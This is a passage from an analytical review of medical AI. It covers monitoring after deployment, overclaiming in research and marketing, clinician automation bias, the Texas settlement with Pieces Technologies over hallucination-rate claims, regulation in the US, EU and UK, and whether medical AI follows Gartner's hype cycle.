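A model's accuracy can change after installation because patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Amusa and colleagues report that one sepsis system produced 43% more alerts when COVID-19 arrived, and the hospital temporarily switched it off. Staff noticed the problem because alerts increased, but they would find it much harder to notice that a model had started to miss patients. Few of the studies in the review describe any ongoing checks.

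In the NHS programme, trusts had to report data on the effects of AI every six months and received no money until they had supplied pre-launch figures. Seven of the ten networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied had trouble providing the data quickly, because staff had to link records from several systems by hand. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) found that only eight of 11 networks had submitted their pre-launch figures by the time of its assessment. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, said he was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools, and that their ability to do so had apparently played no part in deciding which sites got funding.

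Many American hospitals that use predictive models do not report testing them on their own data. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals for *Health Affairs* and found that 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% said they had checked it for bias. Hospitals described their own practices, so a check could mean anything from a careful validation to a quick look at the vendor's dashboard. Hospitals that skip these checks cannot tell whether a tool is helping, which makes it hard to defend when budgets tighten.

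Aravind, an Indian group of eye hospitals that worked with Google from the start, is a better-resourced example. After the eye-screening system went into routine use there, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it on about 1% of the photographs. Checking a small random sample takes less work than rereading every photograph, and other hospitals could do the same if they had specialists to do the grading.

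### Topol's contrast between imaging AI and language models

Topol points out that most clinics do not use AI that reads mammograms, colonoscopy video and retinal photographs, even though researchers have tested it for years, in some cases in large randomised trials. Yet language models have spread to millions of people with little evidence that they improve health. In a March 2026 survey of 1,700 American doctors that Topol cites, 72% used generative AI for at least one purpose and 35% used it for direct patient care. About 12% of American adults use a chatbot every day. Estimates of the share who have asked one about their health in the past year range from 32% to 73%.

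The causes described above explain much of the difference. A doctor who opens a chatbot on a phone needs no contract, committee approval or connection to the hospital's records, and often pays nothing. Topol adds that many uses are an extension of a web search, which regulators do not oversee. Software that reads scans has to go through all of these steps before doctors can use it.

However, the evidence does not fully support Topol's view of low use of imaging AI as mainly a missed opportunity. The colonoscopy trials, for example, leave the effect on cancer uncertain. Topol's retinal examples include models that estimate a person's risk of Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease, and it is unclear what a doctor should do with the result. MASAI is a stronger case, and many Swedish regions did start using AI for mammograms. Topol's point about language models is better supported, since the Kenyan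 clinics and the eye care trial remain among the few tests of these models with real patients.

### What the deployments that scaled had in common

Accounts of successful deployments largely agree on the factors behind them. The Digital Medicine Society lists a clearly bounded task, a place in the existing workflow, testing under real conditions and an organisation that can monitor the system. It adds that successful health systems had dedicated implementation teams and leaders who could absorb the cost of failed pilots, which most lack. Amusa and colleagues emphasise involving frontline staff early, choosing alert thresholds carefully and repeating the training. Duke's Sepsis Watch had all of these. Clinicians helped design the display, a team of rapid response nurses watched it, and after its 2018 launch the hospital doubled its compliance with the recommended three-hour package of sepsis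 care. Staff interviewed by Ramsay and colleagues said that dedicated project managers and local doctors who championed the tools made a clear difference in the NHS programme.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the lists come from interviews or from looking back at deployments that survived, and nobody has shown that the failures lacked the same features. Projects that failed despite an enthusiastic doctor and a good training plan are less likely to appear in a journal. Most of the sites that Amusa and colleagues reviewed were large academic hospitals in rich countries, and much of the evidence on outcomes came from before-and-after studies.

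Some of the successes are also less certain than they appear. The Digital Medicine Society cites the first Kenyan study of AI Consult, but the later randomised trial was inconclusive. The society also reports that AI reading of brain scans doubled the rate of thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery, at 26 NHS hospitals. According to the study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.6% of stroke patients at those hospitals, but also from 1.6% to 2.6% at hospitals outside the evaluation. More stroke centres and longer opening hours could explain part of both increases.

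Randomised trials of warning systems on hospital wards give conflicting results. Amusa and colleagues describe a trial of a system called CONCERN in which the risk of death was 35.6% lower and hospital stays were 11.2% shorter. In a trial of a digital early warning score, neither changed. Both systems worked within ordinary ward care, so fitting into the workflow cannot fully explain the difference. A stronger test would be to give one tool to many hospitals and randomly choose which also receive a project manager, a redesigned patient pathway or a stricter limit on alerts.

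## How overclaiming affects clinical trust and regulation

Some NHS staff choosing between bids for chest X-ray software doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the products apart. Such buyers depend largely on what researchers and manufacturers claim. Several teams have compared these claims with the evidence and found that researchers routinely claim clinical value they have not tested. How this overclaiming affects clinicians' trust is much less clear. Claims also affect regulation, because regulators decide whether to review a product largely by what its maker says it is for.

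### Claims in research papers

Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look better than they are. It can be unintentional, and every statement in it can be true. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 81 non-randomised studies, published up to June 2019, that compared deep learning with experts at reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, the researchers wrote that AI did at least as well as the clinicians. But only nine of the studies were prospective, meaning that they collected new cases for the study, and only six took place in a working clinic. The median study compared the AI with four experts. In 23 abstracts the researchers called AI superior, and none of those abstracts mentioned that prospective trials were still needed.

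An AI system that had diagnosed cataracts in children with 98% accuracy in a non-randomised test did worse in one of the first randomised trials of medical AI. In the trial, which included 350 children at Chinese eye clinics, its accuracy was 87%, compared with 99% for senior consultants. Its treatment recommendations were right 71% of the time, down from 93%. Patients were still slightly more satisfied with the AI, perhaps because it gave a diagnosis in 2.8 minutes, compared with 8.5 for the consultants.

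Later reviews looked at prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. *Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) covers 152 studies of such models from 2018 and 2019. In 21 abstracts the researchers recommended their model for daily practice, and 20 of those models had no external validation. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, searched 62 papers on cancer models for words such as "excellent" and "perfect", judged each in context, and found overly strong wording in 35 papers. That count depends on the reviewers' judgement because there is no agreed formal way to identify spin in such papers. Selective reporting is easier to establish. In one paper, the researchers reported only two of the five algorithms they had planned.

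*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% contained a claim that a new method beat earlier ones, but at most 13% included a test of whether the difference was statistically significant. Among papers on classifying images, the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical lead was about five images. For 86% of the classification papers, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that the probability that the winning algorithm was not really better than the runner-up was above 5%, and for 58% it was above 30%. Many of these claims may still be true, since a claim with a 10% chance of being wrong is usually right. The estimates also rely on assumptions about how often two algorithms get the same images right, which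 the papers rarely reported.

The most recent audit, Feng's (2026) *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, covered 177 studies of multimodal models, which combine several kinds of data, such as a CT scan and blood tests. Nobody had evaluated any of the models prospectively. Researchers still claimed that their model was potentially useful in the clinic, or would improve care, in 84% of the older studies and an estimated 88% of the 96 studies from 2025 and 2026.

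Most of these claims were mild, since Feng's category includes statements that a model "may" or "could" support decisions. More importantly, the claims did not depend on the evidence. Studies that had tested neither the model's value for decisions nor its performance in prospective use made such claims at almost the same rate as all studies. Outright claims of better care rose from 3.7% of the older studies to an estimated 13.7% of the newer ones, but the increase was no longer statistically significant when Feng allowed for studies missing from the main database.

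Feng also found that researchers can exaggerate a benefit without exaggerated wording. A model that combines a scan with blood tests looks better when it is compared with a weak model. In 78 studies whose researchers had built a separate model for every source of data, the combined model raised the AUROC by 0.046 on average over the best single-source model. Leaving out that best model would have raised the apparent gain to 0.108. Researchers built all the separate models in 69% of the older studies but in only an estimated 46% of the newer ones. A hospital that relied on an inflated gain could pay for an extra scan that adds little.

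| Review | Studies | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | 81, up to 2019 | AI at least as good as clinicians in 61 abstracts | 9 prospective studies |
| *Systematic review finds "Spin" practices* | 152, from 2018–2019 | Model ready for daily practice in 21 abstracts | External validation for 1 of the 21 |
| Christodoulou and colleagues | 347, from 2023 | New algorithm better than earlier ones in over 80% | Significance tests in 10% to 13% |
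| Feng | 177, up to September 2026 | Useful in the clinic or better for patients in about 85% | No prospective evaluation |

The reviewers counted different claims in different kinds of paper, so the table cannot show whether overclaiming has become more common. It does show that overclaiming continued after the early years of deep learning. None of the four reviews covered press releases, which contained some of the largest exaggerations about the AI stethoscope and the TREWS sepsis alert.

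### Claims in product marketing

Fewer researchers have studied what companies tell buyers, partly because many companies share their sales material only with customers who request a demonstration. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the marketing of 119 devices with their public clearance summaries. For 15 devices (12.6%), the company advertised AI or used similar terms, although the summary did not mention AI and the device was not on the FDA's list of AI devices. For another eight, the marketing hinted at AI with words like "smart". This comparison measures whether companies exaggerate how advanced a product is, but nobody seems to have checked across many devices whether they exaggerate its benefit to patients.

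Some companies contradict their own claims in disclaimers. *How AI should be used in radiology* examines the official statements of intended use for 139 commercial products. Of these statements, 56 contained disclaimers, and the researchers judged that 13 of the disclaimers contradicted the claim. One company said its chest CT software helps the user confirm whether lesions are present, but also said it does not generate "any diagnosis or potential findings". A radiologist can't tell from such a statement how much to rely on the software, but the company can point to the disclaimer if something goes wrong.

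### What surveys show about trust

Surveys of doctors have mostly measured use, including the American Medical Association's March 2026 survey, in which nearly three-quarters used generative AI. Topol adds that the doctors planned to go far beyond their current use by the end of 2026, notably for help with diagnosis. But use doesn't establish trust, since a doctor can use a tool every day and still check everything it produces. The association's previous survey, published in February 2025, asked more directly about attitudes. The share of doctors who were more enthusiastic than concerned about AI had risen from 30% to 35% in a year, and 47% chose stronger oversight as the regulatory step that would do most to increase their trust. Years of exaggerated claims had evidently not left doctors generally disillusioned.

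Patients are more sceptical. Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 66% of about 2,000 American adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Patients who generally trusted their health system were much more likely to trust it with AI, whereas knowledge of AI made no clear difference. This suggests that patients judge the institution more than the technology, though the survey dates from 2023. Few patients seem to have believed the grander promises about AI. A commentary for the National Academy of Medicine cites a survey in which 19% of patients expected AI to make care more affordable and 20% expected it to improve their relationship with their doctor.

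Specialists blame hype for disappointment with medical AI. In interviews for *The “Magical Theory” of AI in Medicine*, experts described the enthusiasm as uncritical and the expectations as impossible to meet. One regretted that people had presented medical AI as "the silver bullet solution to everything". Hossein Estiri, who wrote the National Academy commentary, predicts that hospitals that chased promises will disappoint their clinicians and patients. These are informed opinions, but neither source includes data on trust before and after a product failed.

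### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

Overclaiming could do harm in two opposite ways. Clinicians who expected too much may be so disappointed by a tool's first mistakes that they ignore it even when it is right, which would waste a useful tool. Or they may believe the claims and accept advice they should have questioned, which would harm patients directly.

The classic evidence for the first effect comes from psychology experiments published in 2015, in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. The participants were not clinicians, and the forecasts covered things such as the later success of business students.

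Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult and nurses at Duke's hospitals often ignored their software, but disappointment is only one possible reason. The Duke nurses were receiving far too many alerts, and some of the Kenyan officers may have been short of time or unable to provide what the software recommended.

The second effect has stronger evidence from clinicians. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of them correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%, so experience protected them only partly.

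In a larger experiment published in *JAMA* the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An accurate model raised this by about three percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. When clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on, their accuracy was still about nine points below the level without AI.

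Doctors who are sceptical of AI may still be misled by its advice. In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave 265 doctors advice about chest X-rays, telling some that it came from AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, though all of it came from people. The radiologists among them rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI. But wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever source they believed it had. Doctors' stated trust in AI is therefore an unreliable guide to how they act on its advice.

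None of these researchers varied what they told clinicians about how good the AI was, so the experiments cannot show that exaggerated claims cause either effect. The closest evidence comes from outside AI. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read abstracts of cancer trials with or without spin. Those who read spin rated the treatment as more beneficial. It is reasonable to expect claims about AI to work the same way, but reading an abstract is very different from relying on software during a shift, when clinicians also learn from the tool's mistakes. A similar experiment with AI would be cheap. Researchers could give clinicians the same software, tell one group it is nearly perfect and the other its measured error rate, and count how many wrong suggestions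 each group accepts.

### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise the condition and treatment of hospital patients. A hallucination is a statement in a summary that has no basis in the patient's record. Staff who believe hallucinations almost never happen have little reason to check for them.

In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients. The announcement gave a hallucination rate of "<.001" at the top and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% further down, which are the same number if the first is a proportion. The company also said it was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024),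 it also advertised rates of less than 0.001% and less than 1 per 100,000, both a hundred times lower than 0.1%.

| Claimed severe error rate | Most severe errors in a million summaries |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Less than 0.001%, or 1 per 100,000 | 10 |
| Less than 1 per million (the company's target) | 1 |

The announcement did not define "severe" or specify whether the company counted errors before or after its human reviewers had corrected them. The definition, the timing of the count and the unit can each change the rate greatly. A note contains many sentences, so an error rate per sentence is much lower than one per note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check every sentence of 450 notes that a language model had written from mock consultations. They classed an error as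 major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The rates in the last two rows, calculated from their counts, show the difference.

| Definition of the error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentences with any hallucination | 1.47% |
| Sentences with a major hallucination | 0.65% |
| Major hallucinations per 100 notes | 19 |
| Major hallucinations and major omissions per 100 notes | 82 |

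A company could honestly advertise the second figure as "less than 1%", even though most notes a doctor reads would contain a major error if omissions count and the errors are spread evenly. The notes came from 18 different set-ups, including some poor ones that the researchers tried and rejected. In one of the better set-ups, 25 notes contained one major hallucination and ten major omissions. The figures don't measure the accuracy of Pieces' software, which summarises hospital records, but they show that an error rate means little unless it is clear what counts as an error and how the rate is calculated.

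A rate as low as 1 per 100,000 is also very hard to prove. If reviewers find no errors in a sample of n summaries, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. They would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support the claim. One hospital's chief medical officer cited the low percentage of summaries that clinicians had edited as a sign of quality. But clinicians also make few edits when they trust summaries without checking them, so a low percentage doesn't show that the summaries are accurate.

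Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time, and investigators found that its advertised accuracy rates were "likely inaccurate". The press release did not include a corrected rate. For five years, Pieces must either explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor confirm the claim. It must also tell customers about the software's known limitations and harmful uses.

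Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. No court ruled on the claims, so the case does not show how often the software made mistakes. Buyers may gain most from the requirement to publish definitions, because a hospital that knows how a company counts errors can do the same count for its own patients.

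Paxton relied on a consumer protection law that covers misleading advertising of any product. The US Federal Trade Commission used similar powers in 2015 against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, phone apps advertised as able to assess melanoma risk from a photograph of a mole. The settlements barred such claims unless the companies had evidence from tests on people. One company paid $17,963 and another $3,930, sums too small to deter a large company. Consumer law also works only after the claims have reached buyers.

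### What the FDA reviews

A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from FDA review, provided that clinicians can check the basis for the advice themselves. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on how it interprets this law.

The main change is that the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the law's other conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, software that listed several suitable antibiotics could avoid review, but software that named one was usually a device. Companies no longer have to add a token alternative to avoid review. Software covered by the new policy is still legally a device, so the agency could change the policy without a new law.

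The change does not cover most of the tools described in earlier sections. Software that reads mammograms, ECGs or retinal photographs still needs clearance, because the law does not exempt the analysis of medical images or signals. Software that supports urgent decisions, such as many sepsis alerts, is also still subject to device rules, because clinicians have no time to examine its reasoning. The exemption is most useful to companies whose language models advise doctors from written records.

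The exemption assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch its mistakes. Jabbour's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because explanations hardly helped clinicians avoid the biased model's errors. But those explanations were highlighted areas of an X-ray, and a written argument with references may be easier to check.

On the same day, the FDA also relaxed its guidance on wellness products, such as wearable monitors. Some of these can now display measurements like blood pressure without review if their makers claim no medical purpose. Both policies depend heavily on a product's intended use, which the FDA infers largely from the maker's statements. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, though many people will use it to find out what is wrong with them. Companies therefore have a reason to make only modest claims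 to the FDA while promoting their products as strongly as they can to customers.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union requires review of more software than the United States does. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher. The manufacturer then needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks its clinical evidence. That evidence can consist of accuracy studies, so certified products have not necessarily been tested in trials.

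The EU's AI Act adds further duties for most of these products, including controls on the quality of training data, human oversight and record-keeping. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules, neither of which generally requires proof that patients do better.

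Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002, which put much medical software in the lowest risk class and let manufacturers certify it themselves. The government has long planned to move such software into higher classes. In 2024 the device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened a programme called AI Airlock to test new products with their makers under supervision. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. NHS England has told hospitals that AI scribes which summarise consultations probably count as medical devices and need at least the lowest class of registration. In the United States, comparable software usually reaches hospitals without FDA review.

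### Stricter evidence or faster access

The case for requiring more evidence before sale rests partly on incentives. Hospitals were already using CAD, Watson for Oncology and Epic's first sepsis model when independent researchers published disappointing results. A company that already has customers gains little from a trial and could lose a lot. If buyers cannot tell a tested product from a well-advertised one, companies that pay for trials are also at a disadvantage. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, argues that if devices that reach the market by faster or less rigorous routes turn out to have more problems, health services should delay wide use of new AI devices until the evidence is robust, and introduce them under close monitoring.

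Delaying the use of AI can also harm patients. Topol describes software that found 73% of hidden pancreatic cancers on CT scans, compared with 39% for radiologists, at a median of 475 days before the eventual diagnosis. Pancreatic cancer is usually fatal because doctors find it late. But earlier detection is a surrogate outcome, and a trial with deaths as its main outcome would take years. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its result for interval cancers, and by then the manufacturer had a newer version. Requiring a new trial for each version would leave hospitals with old software, and would make little sense for software that only measures an organ or sharpens an image.

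Topol favours wider use of imaging AI that researchers have tested thoroughly, but wants trials before doctors rely on language models for diagnosis or treatment. That division is sensible, although the colonoscopy evidence shows that the benefit to patients can remain uncertain even after many trials. For new products, the strength of evidence required could depend on how much harm a wrong answer can do and how easily a clinician can notice the error.

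Health services can also collect evidence while they introduce a tool. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to fund, assessed AI for chest X-rays in 2023. It called for more research before routine funding and said hospitals already using the software should evaluate it. That year, NHS England funded its programme to introduce such tools. If it had chosen at random which trusts went first, installation delays would have provided a comparison group of trusts still waiting for the software, at little extra cost. The EDITH trial of AI in breast screening comes closer to this approach because the NHS is testing the software before deciding whether to use it everywhere.

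## Does medical AI follow a hype cycle?

Few of the available figures on medical AI show the peak, fall and recovery of Gartner's hype cycle, and most technologies do not complete the cycle. If expectations reliably corrected themselves, as the cycle implies, exaggerated claims would do less damage. The cycle also implies that a technology that disappoints its users today will later come into ordinary use. A hospital that believed this might keep paying for a failing tool while it waited for the recovery.

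### How technologies get onto the curve

The idea is slightly older than Gartner's version. In *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, the computing consultant Fosdick (1992) drew one line for how useful a technology is to companies and another for how much publicity it gets. In his graph, publicity peaks before the technology is ready and fades once thousands of companies rely on it. He blamed the trade press, vendors and paid analysts for this pattern, and wrote that he could not verify the graph quantitatively.

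Jackie Fenn of Gartner drew the better-known curve in 1995. It combines publicity and usefulness in a single line. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) attributes the first part of the line mainly to media hype and the second to better performance and growing adoption, so the recovery on the chart is not a return of the earlier enthusiasm.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by consensus. They rely mostly on the amount of hype early in the cycle, and on maturity and adoption later. Typically, fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted a technology when it is in the trough, and about 30% have when it reaches the final plateau. Analysts have described a rule against moving a technology backwards, which makes the charts show steady progress even if there was none. Gartner broke this rule in 2024 by moving two types of AI service back.

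Linden and Fenn also list many exceptions. Some technologies skip the peak and the trough, and others become obsolete before they recover. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, go through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. The full cycle can take from two years to two decades. With so many exceptions, the model fits almost any history, which makes it hard to refute.

### Checks against many technologies

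Researchers can still ask how often the standard pattern occurs. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) compared the model with Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. They suggested studying peaks, disappointments and recoveries without assuming that they follow a fixed cycle.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, over 50 appeared in only one year. He found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner identified early and that then moved along the curve roughly as predicted. Speech recognition looked almost ready on the first chart in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

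*The Economist* made a similar check in August 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These figures are rough because they depend on which technologies are included and how recovery is defined. The technology writer David Gerard observes that advocates of failed technologies like the hype cycle because it implies that success is inevitable.

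*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, simulates a plausible mechanism for the hype cycle in which media attention amplifies expectations, disappointing performance slows adoption, and further learning improves the technology. The simulation produced an overshoot, a slowdown and a recovery. The depth of the trough depended on how strongly the media reacted and how quickly people adjusted their expectations. The researchers had not yet calibrated the model with industry data, so it shows that hype cycles can happen but not how often they do.

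### Expert systems and the forecast for 2000

High hopes for computers in medicine long predate Gartner's curve. In 1970 the American physician William Schwartz forecast in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that computers would transform medicine by 2000. He expected their main effect to come from "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician".

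The most famous attempts were expert systems, programs that apply rules or facts supplied by specialists. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to choose antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 if-then rules. One rule treated a round shape, growth in chains and a certain colour in a laboratory stain as suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7 out of 1, that a bacterium was a streptococcus. MYCIN asked the doctor questions, combined the weights of the rules that applied and recommended drugs and doses. It could also list the rules behind its advice.

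In a 1979 study in *JAMA*, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists. The Stanford specialists' low scores show how much the judges disagreed about good treatment. Ten cases were too few to establish that MYCIN was better, but it performed at about the level of the specialists.

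INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered about 500 diseases in internal medicine. For each disease, its developers recorded how strongly a symptom or test result suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had that symptom or result. The program used these figures to rank the possible diagnoses. Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Jack Myers tested it on 19 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Between them, the cases had 43 confirmed diagnoses.

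| | Diagnoses found, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | 25 |
| Doctors who had treated the patients | 28 |
| Experts who discussed the cases for the journal | 35 |

INTERNIST-1's developers concluded in 1982 that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared, and it could not explain its conclusions. Researchers still use the same journal's cases, and Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI's o1-preview included the right diagnosis among its suggestions for 78% of 143 of them. The two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that what the developers were attempting is now largely possible on written cases.

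MYCIN never entered routine care, for reasons other than poor accuracy. A consultation took about half an hour of typing because hospitals had no electronic records to supply its data. It was unclear who would be legally responsible for the program's mistakes. Specialists also had to keep the rules up to date by hand, as Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors later did for IBM's Watson. By contrast, a smaller Stanford system called PUFF took its data directly from the instrument that measured patients' breathing. Doctors at a San Francisco hospital used it routinely and signed most of its reports unchanged.

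Evidence of benefit to patients was not enough for widespread adoption either. A program developed in Leeds, England, used records of earlier patients to estimate the probability of each possible diagnosis for acute abdominal pain. A 1986 study of 16,737 patients at eight centres reported that doctors' initial diagnoses were right 65% of the time, up from 46%, and that mortality fell by 22%. It was a before-and-after study, and the doctors also received structured forms and feedback, which may have produced much of the gain. The program still did not come into general use.

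In 1987 Schwartz and two colleagues revisited the 1970 forecast, again in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They described real progress in research but warned that major intellectual and technical problems stood in the way of reliable consulting programs. A 1994 study in the same journal tested four commercial diagnostic programs on 105 cases, and the programs found the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of them. By 2000, doctors commonly used computers for billing and test results, but not for clinical reasoning.

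Medical expert systems therefore went through the peak and the fall but did not recover to wide use. Business expert systems did better. Fosdick describes how they became a useful niche tool after developers made them work with companies' existing software, as PUFF also did on a small scale. Linden and Fenn likewise put them among the technologies that survived only in niches.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

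In late 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning possible, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

In a Canadian survey of medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had put them off. But the jobs did not disappear. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, which was 48% more than in 2015, or about a tenth more after inflation. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo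 Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than at the time of Hinton's forecast. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a 29% shortfall of radiologists in 2024.

These figures show that the advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, but not that the technology failed. Radiologists in a Canadian study spent about a third of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans and talking to other doctors. Demand for scans has also grown, so software that speeds up reading can leave radiologists just as busy. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In the MASAI trial, one radiologist with AI did as well as two for most women, which partly supports him. The longer of Hinton's two deadlines passed in late 2026, and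 even in Britain's EDITH trial of AI in breast screening, at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram.

Meanwhile, radiologists adopted AI fairly steadily. In surveys of members of the European Society of Radiology, the share using it rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024. Only 572 people answered the later survey, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true 2024 share may be lower.

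### Devices, papers, money and attention

If medical AI as a whole followed the curve, some yearly measure should show it. The best-documented series come from Stanford HAI.

| Year | AI devices authorised by the FDA | Papers on prospective trials of imaging AI | Papers on AI for drug discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 | 5 | – |
| 2018 | 65 | 34 | 431 |
| 2020 | 114 | 99 | 720 |
| 2022 | 162 | 203 | 1,229 |
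| 2023 | 226 | 282 | 1,470 |
| 2024 | 235 | 417 | 2,100 |
| 2025 | 258 | 536 | 3,311 |

None of the three fell in any year after 2015, including the years left out of the table. The 2025 device count runs only to September. The collapse of Watson for Oncology and the bankruptcy of Babylon's American business had no visible effect on these figures. The closest thing to a pause was in device authorisations, where growth slowed from 40% in 2023 to 4% in 2024. New companies also kept entering the device market, with 103 in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 98 in 2025, whereas Gartner's trough is supposed to bring mergers and failures.

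However, these series measure activity, not the expectations that the hype cycle describes. A device authorised in 2025 may result from an investment made in 2020. The device counts also do not reflect an earlier boom. The FDA authorised only 42 AI devices between 1995 and 2015, yet in those years computer-aided detection (CAD) spread to most American screening mammograms.

Funding reacts faster to changes in mood and is the only series with a clear peak and fall. Rock Health, a research and investment firm, tracks venture funding of American digital health companies, which raised about $8 billion in 2019, $29 billion in 2021, $15 billion in 2022 and about $10 billion in 2024. In the first nine months of 2025 they raised $9.9 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2024, so a recovery had probably begun.

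Disappointment with AI probably did not cause the fall in funding, although the pattern looks like Gartner's curve. Digital health includes video consultations and fitness apps, which boomed during the pandemic. Interest rates then rose, and venture funding fell in most industries. Companies that use AI received 62% of digital health funding in the first half of 2025, so AI appears to have driven the recovery more than the fall.

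News coverage would be closer to what the curve is supposed to measure, but there seems to be no long series for medical AI alone. In a 2017 paper, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and that hopes for AI in healthcare had grown over time. Their data end in 2016, before Watson's worst publicity and ChatGPT. The share of American doctors who were more enthusiastic than concerned about AI rose slightly between the medical association's two surveys, which gives no sign of a trough.

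Gartner placed generative AI past the peak and on its way into the trough in August 2024, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). By March 2026, more than 30% of American doctors were using it for direct patient care. Under Linden and Fenn's rule, a technology reaches the plateau at 30%. Gartner's chart covered business in general, and a technology can be at different stages in different fields, but the chart would still have been a poor guide to what doctors did next.

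### The predicted market correction

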